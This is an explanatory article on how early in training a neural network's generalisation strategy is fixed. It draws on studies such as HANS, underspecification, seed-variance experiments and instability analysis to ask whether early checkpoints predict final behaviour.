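# How early in training a neural network's generalisation strategy is determined, and whether early checkpoints reveal it

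## What a generalisation strategy is, and what it means for one to be determined

Training a neural network sets its weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. Two networks with the same design and training examples can reach nearly the same score on familiar inputs and still give different answers on unfamiliar ones, because several rules fit the examples and the two have learned different ones. Researchers want to know when in training this difference settles, and whether someone could examine a partly trained network and predict which rule it will end up with.

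The early part of training attracts attention because so much seems to happen then. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* lists several changes that earlier work had traced to the first iterations or epochs, including a critical period when defective data does damage that later good data does not repair. Pre-training a large general-purpose model also takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer who could spot a bad run near its start would avoid most of its cost.

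### The basic terms

During training, a neural network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the loss measures how far those predictions are from the correct answers, called labels. Gradient descent then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. One such update of all the weights is a step, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 steps per epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular step.

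When training begins, the weights are set to random values. The examples are then shuffled, and in image training the pictures are often randomly distorted (data augmentation). A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed gives a new run of the same setup. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) call the randomness from data order and augmentation SGD noise, and distinguish it from the initial weights. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random batches of examples.

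Many networks are trained in two stages. Pre-training on broad data produces a base checkpoint, which fine-tuning then adapts using a smaller, task-specific dataset (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026). A fine-tuning run therefore starts from pre-trained weights, so "early" in that run still means after a great deal of learning.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Generalisation usually means making correct predictions on examples that were not in the training set. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) distinguishes generalisation to in-distribution inputs, which are new but resemble the training data, from generalisation to out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from it in some systematic way. A standard test set consists of in-distribution inputs. A generalisation strategy is the rule a network follows on inputs where several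 rules that fit the training data disagree. Such inputs are rare in a standard test set, so test results rarely show which rule a network follows.

A common example comes from natural language inference, where a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A common training set is MNLI, with 392,702 pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks were getting pairs right with a shortcut, the overlap rule: answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The alternative is to use syntax to work out who did what to whom. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an example about a dog and a cat.

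| Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap rule | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat was scared by the dog | The dog scared the cat | entailment | entailment |
| The cat was scared by the dog | The cat scared the dog | entailment | non-entailment |

Syntax gives the correct answer both times. (The cat may also have scared the dog, but the premise gives no reason to think so, and "non-entailment" covers both contradiction and neutral.) Only a network's answer to the second pair is evidence of which rule it uses, and MNLI has very few pairs like it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a network could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on the word "not".

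A standard test can reveal very little about a model's strategy. If contradicting cases are as common in the MNLI development set as in the training set, only six or seven of its 9,815 pairs are contradicting cases, and together they affect accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the data order and the starting weights of the small classifier on top, the scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a spread wide enough to hide the effect of a difference in strategy.

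A diagnostic set avoids this problem by collecting inputs on which the strategies disagree. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), built by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, targets the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, with 10,000 template-made pairs for each. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. The vocabulary lets either noun plausibly act on the other, because a network could judge a pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" on plausibility alone. The two halves have to be scored separately, since a network that follows the overlap rule scores near 100% on the first and near zero on the second, and its overall score of about 50% looks like guessing. Four networks of different designs, all with high MNLI scores, behaved roughly this way, with accuracy below 10% on most of the cases where the shortcuts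 fail. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves.

The two rules give different answers on the cat-and-dog pair, but the pair is a poor test for telling trained networks apart. Its premise is in the passive, and all 100 BERT runs scored between 0% and 4% on passives of this kind. On plain swaps of subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor"), the same runs ranged from 0% to 66%. A diagnostic set therefore has to include cases on which real runs differ, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are.

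A score of 66% also suggests that "the rule a network follows" is a simplification. The BERT model in the original HANS experiment scored 39% on one type of overlap case and 0% on another, which looks more like several habits than a single rule. Editing the inputs gives firmer evidence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to rewrite sentence pairs so that a suspected surface pattern disappeared while the relation between the sentences stayed the same, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. For BERT trained on MNLI, 9 of 10 candidate patterns passed this test, and the method recovered the overlap and negation shortcuts without anyone naming them beforehand.

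### Four senses of "determined"

The statement that a network's strategy is determined early can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different experiment. A little notation keeps them apart. Frankle and colleagues write the rest of training as a function that takes the weights at step *k* and a random draw of SGD noise and returns the final weights. Add the data as another input, and the strategy of the finished network is

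S(W<sub>k</sub>, u, D)

where W<sub>k</sub> stands for the weights at step *k*, *u* for the noise from then on and *D* for the data from then on.

The setup determines a strategy if, given the data and the architecture, every seed produces the same one. In principle, such a strategy could be known before training starts. The Decomposable Attention model, one of the four in the HANS experiment, uses no information about word order, so "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog" are the same input to it, whatever the seed. The training method can also matter. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the learning rule (the procedure that computes and scales the weight updates) affects whether a network that already fits its training set goes on to generalise, and how many neurons carry out the algorithm it learns. If the setup does not determine the strategy, the result is path-dependent,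 meaning that it varies with the details and order of training.

A strategy is settled against noise at step *k* if S stays the same for every *u*, with W<sub>k</sub> and *D* unchanged. To test this, one can copy the checkpoint, finish training the copies with different noise, and compare them. Frankle and colleagues did this with image classifiers and concluded that from an early point the outcome is "determined to a linearly connected region". However, they measured the error along the straight line between two finished networks, not which rule the networks follow on unfamiliar inputs, so applying the result to strategy requires a further assumption. They also note that every network is trivially stable after its last step, so the only informative part of the finding is how early the networks become stable.

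If S stays the same even when *D* changes, the strategy is settled against data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, have a case that comes close. They pre-trained small networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, and in one variant no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The networks formed two separate maps. Training them afterwards on the missing relations did not merge the maps: in none of 25 runs did the network rise above the failing range on a later task that needed both. HANS supplies a case on the other side. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture, it did very well on HANS, so pre-training had not closed off the better strategy. (The extra pairs were there from the first step of fine-tuning, and the experiment cannot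 tell us whether they would have worked near its end.)

The strongest sense is settled against further training, meaning that no ordinary continuation changes the strategy, whether that is more steps, other data, a different learning rate or another round of fine-tuning. Experiments can fail to find an exception, but they cannot prove that none exists. The qualifier "ordinary" is needed because Yang and Park joined the two maps by pulling the network's internal activations towards those of another network trained on mixed data, which is closer to a transplant than to further training on examples.

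If no further training can change a strategy, then new data can't change it, and if new data can't change it, then noise can't either. Neither converse holds. Agreement across seeds also doesn't imply any resistance to new data. For example, BERT failed on passives in all 100 runs, but a few thousand well-chosen examples would probably have changed that.

### Determined is not the same as visible

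A strategy can be determined without being visible. It is visible if an observer can identify it from the checkpoint with the tools available, whereas whether it is determined, in any of the four senses, depends on what further training would do to the network.

Yang and Park pre-trained 278 networks that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned each on a new task, computing angles between pairs of cities. The fine-tuning examples never paired a city in the Americas with one elsewhere, but the test of generalisation did. Accuracy on that test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. For most networks, how well they would generalise was already settled when pre-training ended. When the researchers took seven of the networks and fine-tuned each fourteen times with new data orders, only those near the boundary between good and bad generalisation changed much.

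The usual measures gave little sign of this. All 278 final pre-training losses lay within 5% of one another, and only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. In-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was also a poor guide, since networks that never generalised fitted the task as well as those that did. A linear probe, a simple readout of the network's internal activations, did better. The top tenth of runs by probe score included 7 of the best 15.

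A strategy can also be visible in a checkpoint without being determined. A network's HANS score can show that it follows the overlap rule at one checkpoint, yet the network can drop the rule later. A flat loss curve does not rule this out. Google warns of a "false sense of convergence", when the loss stays constant for many steps before it falls again.

### The chain from basin to decision

Juneja and colleagues brought these threads together. They compared BERT models from many fine-tuning runs and found that the models fell into separate basins, where a basin is a region of weight space in which one can go in a straight line between any two low-loss points without the loss rising (the property known as linear mode connectivity). The basins went with different strategies on diagnostic sets. From this they suggested that one might detect a model's final strategy early in training, though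 they left the building of such a detector to future work. The hope rests on four claims:

1. A run settles into its basin early.
2. The basin carries the strategy.
3. An early checkpoint shows which strategy it will be.
4. The sign is reliable enough to stop or reject a run.

Each claim can fail even if the one before it holds. A run may settle early into a basin that contains networks with different rules, because loss on familiar data defines the basin and the rules agree on that data. Or the basin may determine the strategy, but a developer may be unable to tell from the checkpoint which strategy it is. Juneja and colleagues identified basins by comparing many trained models, and a developer partway through a single run has no other models to compare it with.

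A sign can beat chance and still be a bad basis for a decision. The linear probe, for example, is applied at the end of pre-training, when prediction is easier than it is early on. A developer who used it to keep only the top tenth of the 278 runs would have about 28 networks, a quarter of them good, compared with 5.4% of the whole set, but would have discarded 8 of the 15 good ones. That is useful to someone who needs one good network out of many, but not to someone deciding whether to stop a single expensive run.

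## How much runs with the same setup differ

Early training can determine a network's strategy only if the setup hasn't already done so. The 100 BERT runs show that different seeds sometimes lead to different strategies. It is less clear how common this is, because some very large studies of repeated training seem to show that the seed hardly matters.

### Path dependence

Path dependence, or sensitivity to the details and order of training, covers several questions, which can have different answers for the same network:

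- How much do finished models differ when only the seed changes?
- Do they fall into distinct clusters, or spread out along a range?
- Does a run that has entered one cluster stay there, even after a small push towards another?
- Can someone who pauses a run halfway tell how it will end?
- Do circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular job) survive once they have formed, or does later training replace them?

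High path dependence would make mid-training checks more trustworthy. Suppose a network forms either component A or component B early on, A leads to C, B leads to D, and a network can't have both C and D. Someone who finds C in a half-trained network can then be fairly confident about the finished one. With low path dependence, a further component might form late in training and replace both C and D, so that all runs end up alike. The check would have been accurate at the time and useless afterwards. (In that case, though, a developer could learn what to expect from one finished run.)

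Variation between runs doesn't guarantee that an early check will work. If random events near the end of training cause the variation, a check halfway through can't predict how a run will turn out. Path dependence may also vary from one training process to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether machine learning as a whole is path-dependent. A developer might be able to choose a process with more or less of it.

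### Familiar inputs

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the best evidence that seeds hardly matter. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test pictures, with 1.4 percentage points between the best and the worst. To check whether the best networks were really better, he split the test pictures in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

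Some simple statistics explain why. Suppose that each test picture *i* has its own probability ε<sub>i</sub> that a run gets it wrong, and that errors on different pictures are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins. With *n* pictures, the variance of the test error across runs is then

(1/n²) Σ ε<sub>i</sub>(1 − ε<sub>i</sub>)

For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Only the variance above the predicted amount reflects real differences in quality. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new pictures of the same kind. He estimates 0.034 points for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection.

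Networks trained for only 4 epochs instead of 64 differed far more, with a real standard deviation of 0.52 points. These were separate short runs whose learning rate had already fallen to zero, so they aren't early checkpoints of the long runs. But they suggest that a network can be ahead early in training without being any better at the end.

Jordan also found an exception when he fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, 1,000 times each, on a small set of sentence pairs to judge whether the two sentences in a pair mean the same thing. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Seeds can therefore matter on familiar inputs too, if training is unstable.

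### Unfamiliar inputs

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the 100 BERT runs. McCoy and colleagues report that pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the MNLI development set. If errors were independent, that much disagreement would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.19 percentage points, and 100 runs would typically span about 0.9 points. The runs spanned 1.2 points, so chance differences on individual test examples could account for most of the spread.

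Accuracy on HANS varied too much between runs for chance to explain. On pairs where the overlap rule fails, the standard deviation was 12 percentage points, whereas independent errors on 5,000 pairs would give at most 0.7. The table shows accuracy for the overlap rule and its two narrower versions. The subsequence rule predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent rule does so when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

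| HANS pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Overlap rule gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subsequence rule gives the right answer | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Subsequence rule gives the wrong answer | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Constituent rule gives the right answer | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Constituent rule gives the wrong answer | 3% | 24% | 13% |

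Most of the variation is in one row. Nearly all the runs fail on the subsequence pairs, so the seed made little difference to that shortcut. Among the overlap pairs, accuracy varied most on sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", where accuracy at rejecting "The doctors saw the manager" ranged from 4% to 76%. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that repeating the pre-training as well would make the models vary even more, and Yang and Park's 278 pre-training runs show that pre-training seeds can matter.

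Jordan's ImageNet networks show the same contrast on a smaller scale. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.071 points on a new set of photos meant to match the originals. It was 0.179, 0.181 and 0.257 points on three sets that differ systematically from the training photos, the last of which consists of sketches. This variation is much smaller than on HANS, but the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by more than a point in accuracy on sketches.

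Seeds that did better on one set of unfamiliar pictures did not generally do better on others. A network's performance on one shifted set explained less than 1% of the variation in performance on another, except for two sets that both contain many sketch-like images, where it explained 14%. An early sign that a network will do well on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not help a developer predict how it will do on other kinds.

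### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for these differences. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline selects only for that performance, arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which of those networks it produces.

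They distinguish this from a structural failure, where using the shortcut improves the network's score on the training distribution. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information missing from the rest of the picture, so the network with the best in-distribution score would have to use it, whichever seed it was trained with.

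To check whether a failure is structural, one can train several networks that differ only in their seed and run stress tests, which probe behaviour that an ordinary test set leaves out. If all the networks get worse by a similar amount, the failure looks structural, but if their scores scatter, the pipeline is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues tried this on practical deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found scatter in all four areas.

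If someone stops a run early because of an underspecified failure, restarting with another seed might fix it, but a structural failure needs different data or a different objective. BERT's failure on passives in all 100 runs doesn't clearly fit either category, because a network that understood passives would presumably have scored just as well on MNLI. The runs may all have failed because they shared the same pre-trained weights, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the training data made the shortcut necessary.

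### When runs split into two groups

Scores on HANS are spread along a range, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found much cleaner splits between runs. In one experiment, they trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fit two rules. The hierarchical rule uses the structure of the sentence to find the main auxiliary verb and moves it to the front, while the linear rule relies on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

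Each setup was trained with 80 seeds. When the networks had six layers and 90% of the relevant training sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, most seeds scored 100% but some scored 0%, so networks trained on the same data had learned different strategies.

The amount of variation between seeds depended on the setup. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. When few sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, average accuracy was near zero, so nearly all seeds must have learned the linear rule. When 10% favoured the hierarchical rule, the seeds split, and some still learned the linear rule even when every relevant sentence favoured the hierarchical one. Changing only the data mix or the number of layers can make path dependence appear or disappear within a single task.

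Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sums. Once networks were big enough for some seeds to succeed, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded generally grew with network size. If large models behave the same way, seeds will matter most for abilities that a model is only just big enough to learn.

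The third experiment suggests that seeds can matter on familiar inputs too. The researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pre-trained language model with half a billion weights, reset part of its last layers to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the seeds fell into two groups. In one, the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. In the other, they scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. A version three times larger scored around or above guessing level with every seed.

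The test questions here resembled some of the training data, so this was hardly an out-of-distribution test. Even so, the training loss showed no sign of two groups. Most of the training mix was news, and an average over all of it can hide a failure on the exam questions. The models differed in whether they could do the task at all, which is more a difference in capability than in strategy.

### Lucky seeds and robustness

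A classifier should not change its answer because of a tiny change to a picture. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the share of pictures for which software could prove that no change below a given size would alter the answer. They trained ten networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars.

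The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness varied widely between seeds. At one perturbation size, the software could certify 54.3% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

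Le and Cao then asked whether a seed that produces a more robust network on one set of images also does so on another. They compared results on the first 50 of the 100 images they had checked per network with results on the other 50. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so some networks really were more robust than others. On Mars it fell as low as 31.1%, so they warn against choosing the seed that looks best.

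The Mars result is weak evidence either way. With 100 pictures, independent luck alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and at five of the six sizes of change the observed figure was between 4.9 and 6.3. A correlation of 31% among ten networks is also compatible with no correlation. On both datasets, the researchers stopped each run when it reached a set test accuracy. This kept the accuracies close together, and the networks may have trained for different lengths of time, which could affect robustness.

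### What runs have in common

Many runs follow a similar timetable even when they end up giving different answers. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 50 pre-training runs of language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Changing the seed changed both the initial weights and the order and grouping of the text. At every size, accuracy on standard question sets began to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of the linguistic information that probes could read from the networks was there by about step 10,000. Only two of the 50 runs ended with unusual accuracy, and both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in the loss.

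This rise starts at the point in training where earlier research found induction heads forming. These circuits help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Earlier work on the original Pythia models also found several kinds of circuit appearing at similar points across model sizes. However, van der Wal and colleagues didn't look for induction heads in each of their runs, so it is only an inference that the heads form at the same time whatever the seed.

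Runs may also start by learning much the same thing. According to *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), a network's early performance can mostly be explained by a linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted inputs, and the network retains this as it learns more complex functions. If every run learns the same simple function first, early checkpoints will look alike and reveal little about later differences. But where several linear classifiers do equally well, the initial weights could influence which one a network learns, and the runs would then differ from the start.

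Models trained with different seeds can learn on the same timetable and still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is one in four, this means two models give the same answer about five times in eight. Kappa was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, but the researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer.

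Two networks can follow the same general rule and still make different mistakes on hard questions, so the disagreement at the end of training isn't necessarily evidence of different strategies. Jordan reproduces a proof that, under a condition image classifiers roughly meet, the rate at which two runs disagree equals their average error rate. Showing that strategies differ requires a diagnostic set, and the question sets used for PolyPythias weren't designed for that. The small differences in accuracy between PolyPythias runs therefore don't contradict the large differences on HANS.

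The difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs explains most of the apparent conflict between these results. Jordan's ImageNet experiment shows this most clearly, because the same 1,000 networks were nearly equal on familiar photos and clearly different on sketches. The MMLU experiment and the larger BERT are exceptions. The seed can affect results most when the training data don't determine the answer, or when training doesn't reliably reach a good solution.

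PolyPythias also tested whether checkpoints give early warning of poor accuracy, though not of strategy. The researchers used statistics of the weights to sort checkpoints into five states, then tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the time it spent in each state. The two unusual runs left the normal sequence of states long before their scores dropped. With complete runs of the largest model, the method explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but that is a fit to only ten runs, two of them extreme. With partial runs, it became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

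### Where the differences come from

In Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, varying only one part of the seed (the initial weights, the data order or the augmentation) made test accuracy differ between runs about as much as varying all three. The standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three did.

Training amplified even a tiny change to one weight until two runs differed about as much as runs with different seeds. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a 128-epoch run and kept everything else the same. The resulting network's predictions differed from the unaltered network's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds.

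The later in training Jordan altered the weight, the less the two finished networks disagreed. This shows that individual answers become less sensitive to small disturbances as training goes on. Because he measured disagreement on familiar pictures, the result doesn't show whether the same is true of strategies.

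## When random variation stops changing where a run ends up

In Jordan's experiment, changing a single weight had less effect the later in training he did it. Each run may reach a point after which ordinary randomness no longer changes the outcome much. If that point comes near the start, a run settles into its basin early, which is the first claim in the chain. Frankle and colleagues devised a test called instability analysis to locate this point.

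### How instability analysis works

1. Train a network to step *k* and save its weights.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Finish training both copies with different SGD noise, which gives two sets of final weights, W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>.
4. Build a series of in-between networks with weights (1 − *a*)W<sub>1</sub> + *a*W<sub>2</sub>, where *a* goes from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values.
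5. Measure the error of each in-between network, take the highest value, and subtract the mean error of the two finished copies.

With E for the error rate, the result is

instability = max<sub>a</sub> E((1 − *a*)W<sub>1</sub> + *a*W<sub>2</sub>) − ½[E(W<sub>1</sub>) + E(W<sub>2</sub>)]

When *a* is 0.5, every weight in the resulting network is the average of the two copies' weights. Nobody has trained this network, and averaging the weights of two good networks often produces a bad one. If all the in-between networks work about as well as the copies, the copies are in the same basin.

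Suppose the two finished copies have errors of 8% and 9%, so the mean is 8.5%. If the error along the line peaks at 41%, the instability is 32.5 percentage points. The copies are in different basins, and the network was unstable at step *k*. If the peak is only 9.2%, the instability is 0.7 points. Frankle and colleagues call anything below 2 points stable, to allow for noise, so this network was stable. (Most of the 0.7 isn't even a bump. The line includes its own ends, and the worse end is already half a point above the mean.)

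The line has to be straight, because every network would probably count as stable if the test allowed curves. Earlier researchers had joined independently trained image classifiers by curved paths along which the error never rose.

Repeating the procedure for many values of *k* gives the onset of stability, the earliest step from which the copies all end in the same basin. From that step on, noise no longer changes which basin a run ends in, though it may still change the run's strategy.

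### When image classifiers become stable

Frankle and colleagues ran the test on five networks of different designs, averaging over three sets of initial weights and three data orders for each. They began with *k* = 0, where the copies share only their initial weights. For LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the error rose by less than a percentage point along the line. For the other four, it rose to the level of random guessing, so their initial weights didn't determine which basin they would end in.

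All five became stable later, at the points in the table. The last two columns show the network's test error at that point and at the end of training.

| Network and dataset | Onset of stability | Share of training | Error at onset | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
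| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

The networks became stable at widely different points in training. Those trained on the largest dataset took longest, both in epochs and as a share of training, but the five networks also differ in design, size and training schedule, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these factors matters. The ImageNet figures also depend on which images are used to measure error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than the table shows, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any step the researchers tested.

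Copies made later in training still end up together when they have as much time to drift apart as copies made earlier. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the value of *k*, restarting the schedule of learning rates (the learning rate scales the size of each update). The results were indistinguishable from those of the original experiment, in which later copies trained for fewer steps.

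The two CIFAR-10 networks became stable well before they had finished learning. Their error was still about three times its final value, and their weights were closer to their initial values than to their final ones. The ImageNet networks were closer to their final weights when they became stable, so their stability is less surprising.

Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 had no barrier between them at any later epoch. In a version of VGG-16 with most of its weights removed, copies made at step 1,000 developed a barrier, but it shrank to nothing by the end of training. Comparing half-trained copies can therefore give a different answer from comparing finished ones.

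### What can still change after the onset

Networks in the same basin can be far apart. When two copies of ResNet-20 made at the onset of stability finished training, the distance between their weights was more than half the distance a network travels over all of training. Every network on the line between them reaches full test accuracy, but these networks may not all give the same answers.

Frankle and colleagues counted the pictures that two finished copies classified differently. For the full-size networks, the count was about the same for every value of *k*, and they saw no relationship between the count and instability. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues got a different result with ResNet-20 in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They divided the number of disagreements by the number expected if two networks with the same error rates made independent errors. By this measure, copies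 in the same basin disagreed less than copies in different basins, and copies agreed more the later they were made.

It isn't clear why the two results differ. But in both studies, copies in the same basin still disagreed on some familiar pictures, so the onset of stability doesn't determine a network's individual answers.

Fort and colleagues also measured how learning changes around this time, and they describe a short chaotic phase, in which small random differences decide the basin, followed by a long, calmer one. In ResNet-20 runs of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the similar but harder CIFAR-100, the barrier between copies fell to nearly zero within two or three epochs. It did so even when the learning rate stayed constant, so a scheduled drop in the rate can't explain the fall.

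To examine the calmer phase, the researchers replaced the network partway through training with a linear approximation. In a real network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of all the others, so it shifts as training goes on. The approximation freezes these effects at their current values, so the change in its output is a weighted sum of the changes in the weights. This makes the rest of training much simpler. If the approximation learns as well as the real network, the network no longer needs to develop new ways of representing its inputs.

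An approximation made at the start of training learned poorly. One made after three or four epochs had at most a third of the error, but it still did worse than the real network. The approximation matched a network trained in the ordinary way for all 200 epochs only when it was made after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of training.

Near-linear learning therefore began long after the run had settled into its basin. In between, the network was still changing how it represented pictures, at a slower and roughly constant rate. Its strategy could still have changed within the basin during that time, although Fort and colleagues didn't test for this.

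### The limits of the test

Instability analysis can identify when a run became committed only after the fact. For ResNet-20, showing that the run was stable by step 2,000 requires training two copies from that step for about 61,000 more steps each. A developer hoping to avoid the compute of a bad run would by then have used about twice that much. Published figures for similar networks can suggest roughly when a new run will become stable, but they are averages over a few runs.

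The test also doesn't show which strategy the run leads to, because two copies that both follow the overlap rule can produce the same flat line as two that both use syntax. It doesn't vary the data, so it can't show whether better examples would still change the result. Research on critical periods examines that question.

The test's most serious limit is that it measures error on familiar data. The MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule are too rare to change the error by 2 points, so the test could place two networks in the same basin even if they followed opposite rules on those pairs.

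### Easy and hard examples

An average over familiar data can also hide differences between examples. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) ranked training images by difficulty and ran the test separately on the easy and hard ones.

Their measure of difficulty is the distance between the probabilities a network assigns to the classes and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. They measured this distance a few epochs into training and averaged it over ten runs. Networks learn low-scoring pictures quickly. The highest-scoring pictures have odd angles or unusual backgrounds or are unrepresentative of their class, and some have wrong labels.

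They then made pairs of copies at various epochs as before, but measured the barrier on the 1,000 easiest training pictures, the 1,000 hardest, and 1,000 chosen at random. The barrier was close to zero on the easy pictures even for copies made very early, but stayed high on the hard ones for copies made much later. How a run will treat most of its data can therefore be settled while noise still affects how it treats the difficult part.

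The overall average can easily hide a barrier confined to a small share of the pictures. A thousand pictures are 2% of CIFAR-10's training set, so a barrier of 50 percentage points on those pictures alone would raise the average by one point, and the network would count as stable.

The examples that distinguish one strategy from another may well be among the hard ones. In MNLI, the few pairs that contradict the overlap rule are exceptions to a pattern that works nearly everywhere else, so a network would probably learn them late. If so, the onset of stability for the whole dataset would suggest that the strategy was settled earlier than it was. This is a guess, because Paul and colleagues studied only image classifiers and didn't look at competing rules.

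### Pushing a run once

SGD noise is a crude way to disturb a run because it acts at every step and its strength is hard to adjust. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed it by giving both copies exactly the same batches and distortions after the split. They slightly changed the weights of one copy at the moment of copying, so any difference between the finished networks must come from that change.

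The first experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Perturbing the weights at the start of training by one ten-thousandth of their initial size led to a large barrier between the perturbed and unperturbed networks at the end of training, and so did changing a single weight. Jordan had already seen predictions diverge after such a change, and the barrier shows that the two networks also end in different basins.

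After only 0.5% of training, the same small pushes caused much lower barriers. Halfway through, it took a push about a tenth the size of the initial weights to cause any barrier.

This makes the onset of stability look less like a single moment. The perturbation needed to send a run into another basin grew throughout training, so the measured onset depends on the size of the perturbation used. Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 could withstand ordinary SGD noise from 3% of the way through training. Developers can't assume that a run will withstand a larger change, such as a sudden jump in the learning rate, from the same point.

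The direction of the push also mattered after initialisation. Kwok and colleagues compared pushes in random directions with pushes in the direction that one extra batch of training would have taken. Both kinds produced high barriers at initialisation, but later in training networks were more sensitive to the second kind. A network's resistance to one kind of push therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

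A barrier can also appear between two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, but reordering the neurons to match didn't lower these barriers. Networks separated by higher barriers differed more in their internal activations. Both findings suggest that the pushed copies had learned something different, though not necessarily a different rule for unfamiliar inputs.

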